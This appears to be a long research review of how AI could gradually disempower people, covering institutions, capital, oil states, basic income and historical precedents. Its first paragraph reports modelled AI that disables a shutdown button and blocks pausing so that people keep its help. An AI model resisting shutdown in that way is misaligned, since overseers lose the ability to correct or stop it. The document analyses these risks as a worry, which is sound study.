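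In the same models, the AI usually lets people pause it. More worryingly, for most settings it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It also blocks the pause button if people would lose too much power while it was off. Its reason to resist being turned off grows stronger as people depend on it more. A developer using this objective would therefore need to protect the off switch separately.

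### Aligning whole systems of people and AI

All these proposals start with particular AI systems, in the hope that society will benefit. Researchers working on ecosystem alignment start with the whole system of people, AI and institutions, and ask what would keep it serving people. This is the least developed direction, and researchers have mostly just described the problem.

Full-stack alignment is a proposal to align AI systems and institutions together, using richer descriptions of people's values than their purchases, clicks or votes provide. For a social media site, this would mean changing the recommendation algorithm, the company's targets and the rules of its market to serve the same values. If only the algorithm were aligned, the company might replace it with a more profitable one. Heitzig and Potham object that an approach based on values seems to require AI to understand even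 more about the world than one based on goals.

Hierarchical agency is the idea that groups and their members can both act as agents. A company can pursue a strategy that none of its employees would have chosen, while they use the company to pursue their own careers. Ordinary game theory takes the players as given. Douglas wants an extension that can break an agent into parts or combine several into a larger one, and show how the values of the parts and the whole affect each other. Such a theory would have to allow people's values to change, since institutions shape them. Healthy democracies in turn depend on citizens who want constitutions and elections.

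Douglas suggests that the theory should be able to explain why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralised power. The usual explanation is that it gives Congress, the president and the courts the means to resist each other, and gives the people in each of them a reason to do so. A formal theory would have to explain more than this:

- when members of Congress defend its powers against a president of their own party, and when they put the party first
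- why presidents and generals usually obey courts that have no army
- why similar constitutions in other countries have sometimes given way to dictatorships
- whether the balance would survive if officials in all three branches relied on the same AI

The theory should also explain how far power has been centralised, because the federal government and the presidency have both gained a great deal of power since 1789. A theory that explained only why the balance held would not help predict when the balance might fail.

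Douglas thinks the full problem is extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for early, aligned AGI to solve it. He also worries that a solution could be destabilising and set off a scramble for power. Greenblatt also thinks the problem is hard and would leave it to aligned AI advisers. One reason not to wait is that developers may build AI that is excellent at profitable, easily scored tasks but much weaker at vague questions like this one. For now, work on small cases, such as a committee whose members all use AI, seems more promising than a general theory.

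### Experiments for the next year or two

Researchers could test AI delegates by having volunteers use them to bargain over how to divide a real $100, with some delegates given more computing power than others. If a delegate with 100 times its opponent's computing power won $55 on average, weaker delegates would still be worth having. If it won $90, Kulveit's objection would look very strong. A second round could test whether weak delegates can coordinate, by having 50 people with weak delegates bargain with one company that has a strong one.

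The claim that aligned AI would warn people is also easy to test. Researchers could write realistic case files about companies, charities and town councils, including some whose members are gradually losing control. They could then measure how often models flagged this without prompting, how often they raised false alarms, and whether they became less candid when the AI's operator benefited from the loss of control. In a follow-up trial, researchers could give the best warnings to real associations and see whether anyone acted on them.

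To test considered approval, a company could train two versions of an assistant, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given two weeks later, and assign users to them at random. Fewer users of the second version should regret acting on its advice. To test refusal, researchers could split a simulated power grab into small tasks across hundreds of conversations and record how much of it a model completed. They should also ask the model to help organise lawful protests, because a model that refused both would protect whoever was already in power.

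Researchers should test Ellis and colleagues' method in a longer trial in real workplaces. They could assign the assistant to some members of each team and check whether the other members lose influence, as the bystanders did in Yang and colleagues' study. They should also record whether employers keep as many programmers.

Research on AI delegates is the most likely to backfire, because better delegates make delegation more attractive. Suppose someone lets a mediocre delegate make 100 decisions a year, and 10% go against her wishes. A better delegate gets only 2% wrong, so she trusts it with 1,000 decisions. The number that go against her wishes rises from 10 to 20, and she gets less practice making decisions herself. She could still be better off, since Sharma and colleagues are right that deferring to AI isn't disempowering in itself. But a trial that measured only the error rate would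 miss these effects. Researchers should also count how many decisions people hand over, and take the delegate away for a week at the end to see how well people manage without it.

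## Which institutions would still serve people who are no longer needed

Even a perfect AI delegate can only use the rights its owner has. Those rights depend on institutions that developed in societies that could not function unless most people worked, paid taxes and obeyed the law. An institution is robust to gradual disempowerment if it would keep serving people once it no longer needed their labour, taxes and obedience.

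An institution can survive without still serving people. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend it. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud used monarchy as an example of how somebody can own everything, have absolute power and still end up as a figurehead. Voters could also become figureheads, even in a country that still held elections on schedule.

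### Five institutions under the test

Nobody has tried this test on a real society, so the table gives judgments about incentives.

| Institution | What holds it in place now | What AI could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | Police and courts, and the state's need for people to work and invest | Most of that need | Law, and large owners' interest in secure property |
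| Elections | Losers expect another chance, and officials, soldiers and crowds resist cheating | Much of the resistance | Rival politicians' wish to settle disputes without fighting |
| Courts | Officials carry out rulings, and businesses need reliable contracts | Officials who would refuse an unlawful order | Businesses' need for contracts, and AI that follows the law |
| Tax-funded government | Revenue depends on people earning money | Most revenue from wages | Votes, and officials' sense of duty |
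| Security forces | Soldiers and police can refuse orders | Most of the soldiers and police | Divided command, and limits built in beforehand |

Governments respect property partly because people who fear losing it stop investing and working. If AI did most of the work, a government could take ordinary people's homes or savings with little effect on output, but it would still lose a lot by scaring off the firms that run its data centres. Productive property would therefore be safer than a pensioner's flat. Losing property would also hurt people more than it does now, because those living on dividends would have no wage to fall back on.

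Powerful rivals need some way to decide who governs, and AI doesn't obviously weaken this reason for holding elections. But elections can serve this purpose without giving everyone a vote. Eighteenth-century Britain held fiercely contested elections in which only a small minority of adults could vote.

Commercial courts would probably last, since companies run by AI would still need to enforce contracts. Courts that protect individuals from the government are more fragile because the government loses by obeying them. One substitute for these courts is AI that refuses unlawful orders. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* calls for research on what such an AI should do with an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down. An AI that refuses the order is acting as a judge, but if it complies, the harm may be done before any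 court hears the case.

A government funded by taxes on wages benefits financially when its citizens are healthy and well educated. If its revenue came from AI instead, schools and hospitals would cost money without bringing any in, and only votes and goodwill would keep them open. AI could weaken this financial incentive earlier than the government's other reasons to serve its citizens, such as needing soldiers, because AI can replace office workers well before it can replace an army.

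The security forces matter most, because every other institution ultimately relies on them. A court can order a company to return a stolen house, but somebody has to evict the company. An election changes the government only if the army takes orders from the winner. If a few people commanded a fully automated army, the other four institutions would serve the public only as long as those people allowed it.

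Some evidence suggests that institutions can serve people they don't need. Many countries pay for lifelong care for people with severe disabilities who will never work. But the state does need the voters and taxpayers who support this spending, and they support it partly because they or their children might need care themselves. The spending shows that moral conviction can protect a minority, but not whether it could protect nearly everyone.

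### Is owning capital enough?

Many people who expect AI to end most paid work still think humanity will stay in charge, because people own the companies, land and machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for this view by considering three cases. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers could drive wages down to the cost of running them. If wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

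The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives five reasons for doubt, drawing on how landowners lost ground to industrialists:

1. Capital changes form. Farmland used to be the main kind of wealth, until factories and railways offered much higher returns. Owning most of today's capital doesn't guarantee owning much of whatever replaces it.
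2. Nobody can invest in everything. Index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, which often need little outside money.
3. Owners can't capture all the gains. A landlord who knows what each field yields can raise the rent until the farmer has nothing left over. But an investor who can't tell which new businesses will earn 5% and which 50% has to offer them similar terms, and the best ones keep the difference.
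4. Small leaks add up. If owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they are down to half after 69 rounds. If they lose 10%, it takes seven. Millidge thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value.
5. Owners have limited control. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know more still and act faster. People could lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

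The fourth reason assumes that none of the AI systems' share returns to people. If people lose 10% of their share in each round but taxes return 5% of the AI systems' share to them, they end up with a third of the total instead of almost nothing. The argument about capital therefore depends partly on whether governments would keep collecting the tax.

AI systems also need some way to own things before wealth can pass to them. One reader replying to the forum version, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, points out that existing law doesn't recognise AI property at all. Another argues that if people solve alignment, they will probably keep most of the capital. On this view, the landowners would have fared very differently if they had employed industrialists and workers who were fully dedicated to making them richer.

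This reply answers the first three reasons well, because loyal AI investors could find the new kinds of capital as quickly as anyone else, but it is weaker on control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no competitive reason for AI to own capital, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it. But a person who never checks has very little influence over what the money does. An AI could also run a foundation without legally owning anything, because a foundation can hold assets without having owners, and its human trustees could sign whatever they were given.

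Millidge proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without people. He is fairly hopeful about this because he sees little economic incentive to build such systems when obedient ones are available. A reader disagrees, arguing that an AI able to pursue long-term goals would be worth more, just as an employee with that ability is.

Even if humanity kept all its capital, most individuals might not. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts Thomas Piketty's finding that large US university endowments have earned higher returns than small ones. Larger funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. If a small saver earned 5% a year and a large fund earned 7%, after 50 years the saver would have about 11 times the original sum and the fund about 29 times. This difference in returns matters more as capital's share of income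 grows. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share will probably fall towards zero eventually, though wages might still rise in absolute terms.

Capital ownership could therefore protect people who already own a lot, have loyal AI and live under a government that enforces their claims. Everyone else would need someone to give them capital or income, and would need to be able to keep it.

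### When the pie grows faster than the slice shrinks

The most common reassurance is that people could lose most of their share and still be better off. Millidge himself thinks living standards will probably rise while humanity's share of the economy shrinks. The arithmetic is simple:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that people direct | 90% | 20% |
| Amount that people direct | 90 | 200 |
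| Amount that AI systems direct | 10 | 800 |

People now command more than twice as much as before, although they no longer have a majority share. Their share fell to two ninths of what it was, so total output had to grow 4.5 times, to 450, for them to break even.

With enough growth, giving away even a tiny share of wealth could end poverty. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* uses the example of American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift was worth $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take about 375 years at 3% growth a year, but only eight years if wealth doubled every six months.

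People would keep the 200 only if several further conditions held, most importantly that those who direct the other 800 don't take it. Before the change, AI systems directed a ninth as much as people did. Afterwards, they could match everything people had by spending a quarter of their own resources on lobbying, lawsuits or weapons. They might not try to take the 200, but people could no longer rely on outspending them if they did.

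People also have to use the 200 to buy what they need, including land. If people and AI systems each spent the same fraction of their resources on land, people's share of it would fall from 90% to 20%, however fast the economy grew. People might still live well on a fifth of the land, but not if AI systems spent a larger fraction of their resources on it than people did, leaving people with even less.

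People stay better off only if their share of output stops shrinking or output keeps growing fast enough to make up for the decline. If output doubled again to 2,000 while the human share fell to 4%, people would have only 80, less than they started with.

Finally, the total doesn't show how it is divided among people. If the richest tenth directed half of the original 90 and nine tenths of the later 200, the amount left for everyone else would fall from 45 to 20, so most people would be poorer even though humanity as a whole was richer.

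The growing-pie argument is a good reply to the claim that a falling share of resources must mean falling living standards. It is a much weaker reason not to worry about losing control of most resources, because people who control only a fifth depend on others to maintain the conditions that make that fifth worth having.

### What oil states show

Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income, are the closest existing case of governments that can do without much of what their citizens produce. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, controlling for income, religion, previous level of democracy and OECD membership. It estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10.

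Ross also tested why oil might make governments less democratic. Oil might let rulers avoid taxing people, who then demand less say in government. It might also pay for patronage, or for soldiers to suppress opposition. When Ross added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending reduced it by 6%. These reductions are small, and the effect of taxes faded within two or three years, so the results offer only modest support for the idea that governments listen to people because they need their taxes.

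Exports of food and other crops had no such harmful effect. Ross notes that farming employs more people for the same value of exports and sends less money directly to the state. This fits the idea that needing workers matters, but his data can't separate the effect of needing workers from the effect of who receives the money.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding. They argued that countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that researchers haven't measured. For instance, a badly governed country might fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their reliance grew, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26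 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Oil had no clear harmful effect before the 1970s, but since about 1980 it has made dictatorships much less likely to become democracies. Countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had noticed that oil states were gradually becoming more democratic, but hadn't compared them with other states, which were democratising faster.

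Andersen and Ross think the change came from nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. By one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of the profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit they can't prove this was the cause. They estimate that even in oil-producing countries after 1984, oil explains only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores.

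Oil's effect on democracy also varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Even so, Ross (2013) concludes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there is robust evidence that petroleum keeps authoritarian regimes in power, and the later comparison with countries without oil supports his conclusion.

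Norway is an exception. It sells a great deal of oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a rich democracy when it found oil, and in Ross's 2001 model, oil harms democracy less in richer countries. The model predicts that a country of 20 million people that discovered $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points of democracy if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Andersen and Ross also mention studies finding that oil preserves dictatorships but has no average effect on democracies.

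Norway is only a partial test, though. In 1995, its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait. The country still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers, and collects taxes from them. Nobody knows how Norwegian politics would change if the country needed none of them.

AI income resembles oil income in that it can come from a few large sites that employ few people, and a government could fund itself from it without taxing wages. But most of it now goes to companies, as oil profits did before nationalisation. If Andersen and Ross are right about the cause, the danger from the state would grow sharply once the government took over the AI companies or most of their profits. High taxes on AI to fund a basic income could therefore create the same danger. Leaving the money with the companies avoids this problem but gives their owners more power to influence the government.

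In other ways AI could be worse than oil. A ruler with oil money still needs people to work as soldiers and censors, whereas AI could do those jobs itself. Oil therefore leaves him with many people to keep loyal, which limits what he can do to everybody else. On the other hand, AI is spreading first in rich democracies, which oil seems to harm least, and AI tools could help citizens as well as rulers.

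The oil evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that AI income will help existing authoritarian governments stay in power, but much less reason to expect that AI income alone would bring down an established democracy. It also can't settle what happens when the government no longer needs soldiers.

### Paying people: basic income and shared capital

A basic income is the simplest way to support people who can't earn wages, but whoever pays it can stop. Voters have protected pensions so far, but a basic income would need protection even if votes came to matter less. Writing it into a constitution would help only while courts could enforce the constitution. The state would also have to provide income that people used to earn by working.

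One takeaway from the December 2025 workshop on the world after AGI was that a proper global basic income would be enormously expensive. A critic replied online that AI would create so much wealth that even 1% of the AI companies could give everyone on Earth a much better life.

Both could be right at different times. Paying every person $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of current world output. Funding that from a 1% stake would require AI companies to pay their owners $3,000 trillion a year, about 25 times current world output. If AI made everything ten times cheaper, $1 a day would buy as much, and the companies would need to pay out $300 trillion a year, still more than twice current output. The critic's proposal therefore needs extraordinary growth as well as cheaper goods.

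The difficult period comes before that growth arrives. A defender of the workshop's conclusion added that people would either have to set up a global system in advance and make it survive the transition, or demand one later, when they might have little leverage. This seems a stronger worry than the final cost, because somebody would have to agree to pay even if world output rose tenfold and $10 a day took only 2.5% of it.

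Support is harder to withdraw when people receive capital instead of income, because a government would have to take something they already own. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) lists universal capital accounts, dividends from the AI industry and public ownership stakes among the options for researchers to test. It acknowledges that none of them has much direct precedent on a large scale.

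If people could sell their shares, many of the poorest would probably sell early to pay their bills, but a ban on selling would make the shares less useful in an emergency and give people less control over them. Pooling small accounts into one large fund could earn ordinary people the higher returns that large endowments get. But the fund's managers would vote everyone's shares, and a government that appointed the managers could control much of the economy through its citizens' shares. One compromise would be to pool the money among several competing funds and let members replace the managers or switch funds.

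It is also unclear who would pay for the accounts if a tax on AI profits funded them. The tax might fall on shareholders, on customers through higher prices, or on workers whose employers had less to spend. Anthropic notes that there is little evidence on who would bear such taxes or how they would affect the adoption of AI. Without that evidence, a country that taxed AI to help displaced workers could end up collecting much of the tax from those same workers.

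Shared capital does better than a fixed income on the robustness test, as long as people receive it while governments still need them. It also gives them a claim to a share of growth, whereas a fixed income would shrink as a fraction of the economy. But neither gives people leverage if the government can seize the assets, so both depend on courts and security forces to protect them.

### Keeping people in the process

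Other proposals would preserve people's say directly. Democratic institutions are slow compared with AI, so a ministry using AI agents might draft, approve and carry out a policy before a legislative committee first met. Longview Philanthropy warns that checks and balances will weaken if legislatures and courts don't keep pace, and proposes giving both their own AI tools to examine what the government is doing. It also wants governments to be required to keep their AI agents' logs as official records.

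Speeding up democracy is risky because some procedures are slow on purpose. If voters could rewrite a constitution in an afternoon, it wouldn't protect anyone from a wave of panic or a clever AI campaign. It makes sense to let democracies stop things faster while keeping the removal of protections slow. For example, a legislature could have the right to suspend any government AI system within 48 hours, but the suspension would end after 90 days unless the legislature renewed it after a full debate. The suspension would work only if the people running the system obeyed it.

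Laws could also reserve jobs such as judging criminal cases or commanding troops for humans. Military decisions have attracted the most attention. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi did include a narrower agreement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

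A promise of human involvement in military decisions can mean very little. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an hour has an average of 3.6 seconds for each. A fully automated army with a single human commander would also comply with a rule about human control, but the public would be little better off than if no human gave the orders. Longview Philanthropy therefore asks for research on chains of command that would keep control of autonomous weapons from becoming too centralised.

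Requiring humans in certain roles also has drawbacks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. Patients would suffer if the law required human diagnosis after AI had become much more accurate. Competition makes the problem worse, since leaders who slowed their army by requiring human approvals might fear losing to a country that didn't.

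The best candidates are therefore roles in which people's willingness to refuse matters more than their skill. Certifying an election, detaining a citizen and ordering troops onto the streets are examples. These decisions are also fairly rare, so involving several people from different institutions would cost little. Requiring a person to approve every loan would be expensive, and people would probably rubber-stamp many of them.

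Governments could also create jobs. Anthropic wants to fund trials of guaranteed work in public roles for people who have lost their jobs, along with paid posts in schools, libraries, parks and the arts. This work could benefit communities and the people who do it, but it wouldn't restore much of workers' bargaining power, because their employer wouldn't need the work.

### Bargaining through AI

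The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people have clear rights and nothing hinders bargaining, they will agree to any change that benefits them all. In practice, bargaining takes a lot of time, effort and money, especially for large groups. AI delegates could greatly reduce all three. The announcement for the May 2026 workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed Seb Krier's talk on the idea, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale".

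Suppose a data centre's noise bothers 10,000 residents, each of whom would pay up to $50 for quiet. Together they would pay up to $500,000, and soundproofing costs $300,000, so everyone could gain from a deal. Today the residents might never organise one, but their AI delegates could do it in minutes.

If the residents have a right to quiet, the company pays for the soundproofing, but if the company has a right to make noise, the residents pay $30 each. In the second case, if the residents have become so poor that they can afford only $20 each, they can raise just $200,000, which is not enough, and the noise continues. Easy bargaining therefore helps people use the rights and money they have, but doesn't replace what they have lost.

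Shared benefits also encourage free-riding. If the residents have to pay for the soundproofing, each has a reason to claim that the noise doesn't bother them and let the others pay. Delegates that faithfully served their owners might tell the same lie. A town could solve this by voting to charge everyone $30, but it would then be relying on a government again.

Bargaining at scale looks most useful for resolving the many local conflicts that AI will create while people still have votes and property. It is poorly suited to holding the whole system together, because it depends on people already having enforceable rights.

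### One strong authority or many weaker ones

Several of these designs need an authority strong enough to enforce them. A central authority could tax AI companies that would otherwise move abroad, and could stop countries from weakening protections to get ahead. But if that authority stopped serving people, they would have nowhere else to go.

Suppose any government has a 10% chance of turning against its people in a given decade. Under a single world government, everyone faces that risk at once. With five governments whose risks are independent, the chance that all of them turn is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Dispersing power is much safer if the other four can contain a government that turns. It could be more dangerous if that government grows faster because it has stopped spending money on its people, and the others have to copy it or lose. The risks also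 wouldn't be independent if all five governments used the same AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a central authority may be unnecessary. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people could agree not to compete in ways that would destroy them all, and truthful AI could help them see the need. This is a reasonable argument that the leaders would avoid losing everything, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because the same few dozen people could coordinate to protect their own position first. The post considers extreme concentration of power about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI disempowering all humans.

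Longview Philanthropy leans towards dispersal, within limits. It wants allied democracies to share the computing power behind advanced AI, so that no single country holds it all, while staying well ahead of authoritarian rivals. It also warns that economic upheaval could push governments to nationalise AI development, and asks what could provide security without that risk. However, competing with authoritarian states could pressure democracies to cut the checks that make them worth defending.

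A more promising approach is to set a few rules centrally but divide the power to enforce them. For instance, countries could agree on limits for automated armies. Inspectors from several rival countries would check compliance, and no inspectorate would command its own forces. This would be slower than a world government and might fail if a powerful country refused inspection, but the other countries would see the failure while they still had the means to respond.

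### What funders are paying for

Research on these institutions now has substantial funding. Longview Philanthropy called for proposals in twelve areas by 2 July 2026 and expected most grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year. Three weeks after that deadline, Anthropic announced a $200 million fund with five priorities. Anthropic plans for most grants to be $5 million to $30 million, which would pay for about 7 to 40 projects.

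| Question | Longview Philanthropy | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How to support people without wages | Models and institutional designs | Large trials of income, jobs and capital accounts |
| Who would bear taxes on AI | Analysis of tax and redistribution systems | Comparisons of different taxes |
| How to oversee AI in government | A priority | Not a priority |
| How to control automated weapons | A priority | Not a priority |
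| What happens when the state no longer needs people's taxes | Part of one priority | Not a priority |

Anthropic's fund is better suited to studying what helps people than whether that help would last. A trial can show whether recipients of a long-term income are healthier, or take part more in civic life, which is one of the outcomes Anthropic wants to measure. It can't show whether a government would keep paying them after it stopped needing them. Anthropic also suggests something closer to a test of institutions under strain, a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand its job programmes to see how they would cope with a major disruption.

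Anthropic also has an interest in the results, since it would have to pay some of the taxes the fund will study. Outside researchers will do the work, but governments and independent charities should fund research on some of the same questions.

Longview Philanthropy comes closer to the robustness test because it asks what will replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. But it wants proposals to focus tightly on a small group gaining control. A project on how everyone, including the owners and politicians, might slowly lose influence to AI-run organisations would be harder to fit within that focus, and it wouldn't fit Anthropic's priorities.

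Neither agenda mentions whether property rights would survive, although many hopes depend on them. Lawyers could do some of that research cheaply by working out, country by country, whether an AI-run company or foundation could already end up with no human owner, which laws would have to change to prevent that, and who would have the right to shut it down.

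## What history, simulation and forecasting can settle

No society has yet run without needing most of its people, so nobody has seen how such a society would treat them. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, from past groups that lost power, from simulated societies and from forecasts. In practice, they can answer a question only if it passes four tests:

1. People agree on the quantity. Historians can count how many members of parliament came from landed families, but to say how much influence those families had, they first need a definition of influence.
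2. The data exist, or somebody can collect them.
3. Something varies, so that researchers can separate causes. If every country automated its offices and cut its welfare budget in the same year, nobody could tell which change had done the damage.
4. The answer arrives before the decision it should inform. A 20-year study of basic income is no help to a government that must choose in five.

The third test is the hardest for gradual disempowerment. Governments have varied in how much they need their people, as the oil states show, but none has been able to do without them entirely.

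### How the British aristocracy lost power

In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they largely missed out on the new wealth.

The standard account of the British aristocracy's decline is David Cannadine's 1990 history. In the 1870s, some 7,500 families owned four fifths of the land in the British Isles. Peers could block bills in the House of Lords and in effect chose hundreds of members of the House of Commons. Their younger sons found posts in the army, the Church and the civil service.

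| | When they lost it | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the Commons | They held 394 of 652 in 1880 and barely a tenth between the wars | A few individual careers |
| Veto over laws | 1911 | Seats in the Lords, and the right to delay and amend bills |
| Government jobs through connections | From about 1900 to 1911, one ministry at a time | Honorary posts, such as mayor or governor-general |
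| Land | Large sales from 1918 to 1921 | Some great estates, especially in cities |
| Personal wealth | From the Second World War | By the 1980s, as much as in Victorian times after inflation, but less relative to other people |

In the late 1870s, cheap American wheat, bad harvests and cattle disease began to bring down the value of farmland. Aristocrats kept political control for about another 25 years. After the Liberals won power in 1906, the House of Lords blocked much of their legislation, and in 1909 it rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. The Liberals responded with the Parliament Act, which ended the Lords' veto. The land sales followed, and in 1921 *The Estates Gazette* announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years, though *England Changing Hands* treats the figure with caution.

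*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tracks the wealth of hereditary peers through records of what they left when they died. Their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression, even relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. The data leave out land held in family settlements, so they may miss part of the earlier loss. Even so, peers seem to have lost their veto about 30 years before their wealth began to decline seriously. If people lost influence to AI before they lost wealth, their prosperity would be a poor sign that they were still in charge.

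The House of Lords may also have made the loss of power easier for aristocrats to accept. The New York Review of Books argues that keeping their seats there did more than anything else to persuade them to give way without much resistance, because they could believe they still had influence. Elections that no longer decided much could have a similar effect on voters.

The causes of the decline are harder to establish, because cheap grain, wider voting rights, new taxes and two world wars all came within about 70 years. Comparisons within the class help a little. Businessmen who became peers were much richer than the old landed families, but the gap disappeared over time. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* takes this as a sign that post-war politics and taxes did more harm than aristocratic habits. Older histories put more weight on those habits and on the fall in land values, so historians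 still disagree about the causes of one of the best-documented losses of power.

The biggest difference from gradual disempowerment is that the aristocrats lost power to other people. Britain still needed workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and the laws that protected these people also protected dukes. A duke's younger son could become a banker or a lawyer. People who lost their place to AI would have no such jobs to move into, and perhaps no larger group whose legal protections they could share.

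History also can't settle whether such a loss would be bad. A commenter on Beren Millidge's essay uses the example of the aristocracy to argue that peaceful disempowerment needn't be bad if AI agents deserve control of the future as much as human children do. That argument depends on whether they do deserve it, which is a moral question.

### Samurai and the East India Company

Douglas also suggests studying Japan's Meiji Restoration and Company rule in India. Japan's samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials, roughly one in 20 of the population, who lived on stipends funded by taxes on peasants. The government that took power in 1868 abolished the lords' domains in 1871, began conscripting commoners in 1873, and in 1876 replaced the stipends with bonds that gave most samurai a much smaller income. When some samurai rebelled in 1877, a largely conscript army defeated them.

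Japan's samurai stipends are an uncomfortable precedent for a basic income. The state cut the payments once it had other soldiers, and the largest revolt came after the samurai had lost their monopoly on force. But former samurai led the new government, which relied on peasants for taxes and troops.

The East India Company took control of Bengal without abolishing its government. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and for years the local ruler kept his title and court while the Company controlled the revenue and the army. Titles and ceremonies are therefore weak evidence of who governs. The Company still relied mostly on Indian soldiers, and in 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied. The British government suppressed the revolt and took over from the Company the following year. Anyone with an automated army would face a much lower risk of mutiny.

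Jedlička draws on many historical parallels but treats them as mainly heuristic. That is fair, but a single case can still refute a sweeping claim. The British aristocracy owned most of the country's land and still lost political control, so owning most of the land doesn't guarantee that a group will keep control. A few cases can't show how often such a group loses control, or what would happen in a society where nobody's work was necessary.

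### Simulated societies

Researchers can change one thing about a simulated society and run it again. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that small economies of AI agents could help show when political systems are stable and what drives cultural change, though he called the existing models ridiculously oversimplified. Douglas wants to know how well groups of AI agents can escape a bad situation when no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

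Simulating societies with artificial agents is older than language models. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes Sugarscape, a 1990s model in which agents with simple rules move around a grid to collect sugar. With a few added abilities, the agents develop borders and cross-border trade. This shows that simple rules can be enough to produce borders, but not that real borders arose that way.

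Language models allow much richer behaviour in simulations. Holme and Tsvetkova describe an early example in which 25 agents played the inhabitants of a village. Each agent had a written background and relationships, and together they organised a Valentine's Day party.

A 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested how conventions spread in groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents picked a name from a shared list and earned a reward if they picked the same one. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The groups still settled on a common name. They sometimes favoured particular names even though agents tested alone had no such preference, and a small committed minority could switch the whole group to another name.

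These results are useful evidence about AI agents, which will increasingly deal with each other, but much weaker evidence about people. If simulated citizens revolt after their government stops needing taxes, the agents may be imitating texts the underlying model was trained on, which include many accounts of revolutions and perhaps papers on gradual disempowerment. The researchers also decided whether citizens could strike and whether the government could ignore them, and those choices may have determined the result.

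Adding more agents doesn't solve this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1, averaging over 1,000 agents is about as accurate as averaging over ten independent ones. Different set-ups can also give opposite results. Holme and Tsvetkova cite research in which language models cooperated slightly more than people in economic games, and other research in which they cooperated less.

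To trust a simulation as a guide to human societies, researchers would need to do at least the following:

- Predict something that isn't in the training data. They could simulate a basic income trial before its results come out, publish the prediction and then compare.
- Predict the effect of a change. A simulation could match today's voter turnout and still be wrong about what a basic income would do to it.
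- Repeat the simulation with other models and unfamiliar wording. If citizens revolt when the story is about a government but not when it is about a beekeepers' guild with the same incentives, the story is driving the result.
- Beat a simple rule, such as predicting that nothing will change.

Simulations of long-term behaviour would be especially hard to validate. Holme and Tsvetkova note that language models seem worse at reproducing how people plan and how they learn through repeated trials, both of which matter a great deal over the years that gradual disempowerment would take. Even a simulation that passed every check would have been tested only against societies that need people, so its results might not hold for societies that no longer do.

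### Models trained only on the past

Duvenaud is also working on a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting for the future:

1. Collect text from before a certain date, such as the end of 1930, and train a language model on nothing else.
2. Ask the model to predict later text, such as newspaper headlines from 1940, and score how much probability it gave to the real ones.
3. Improve the prompts and other tools around the model until its predictions get better.
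4. Use the same tools with a current model to predict the headlines of 2035.

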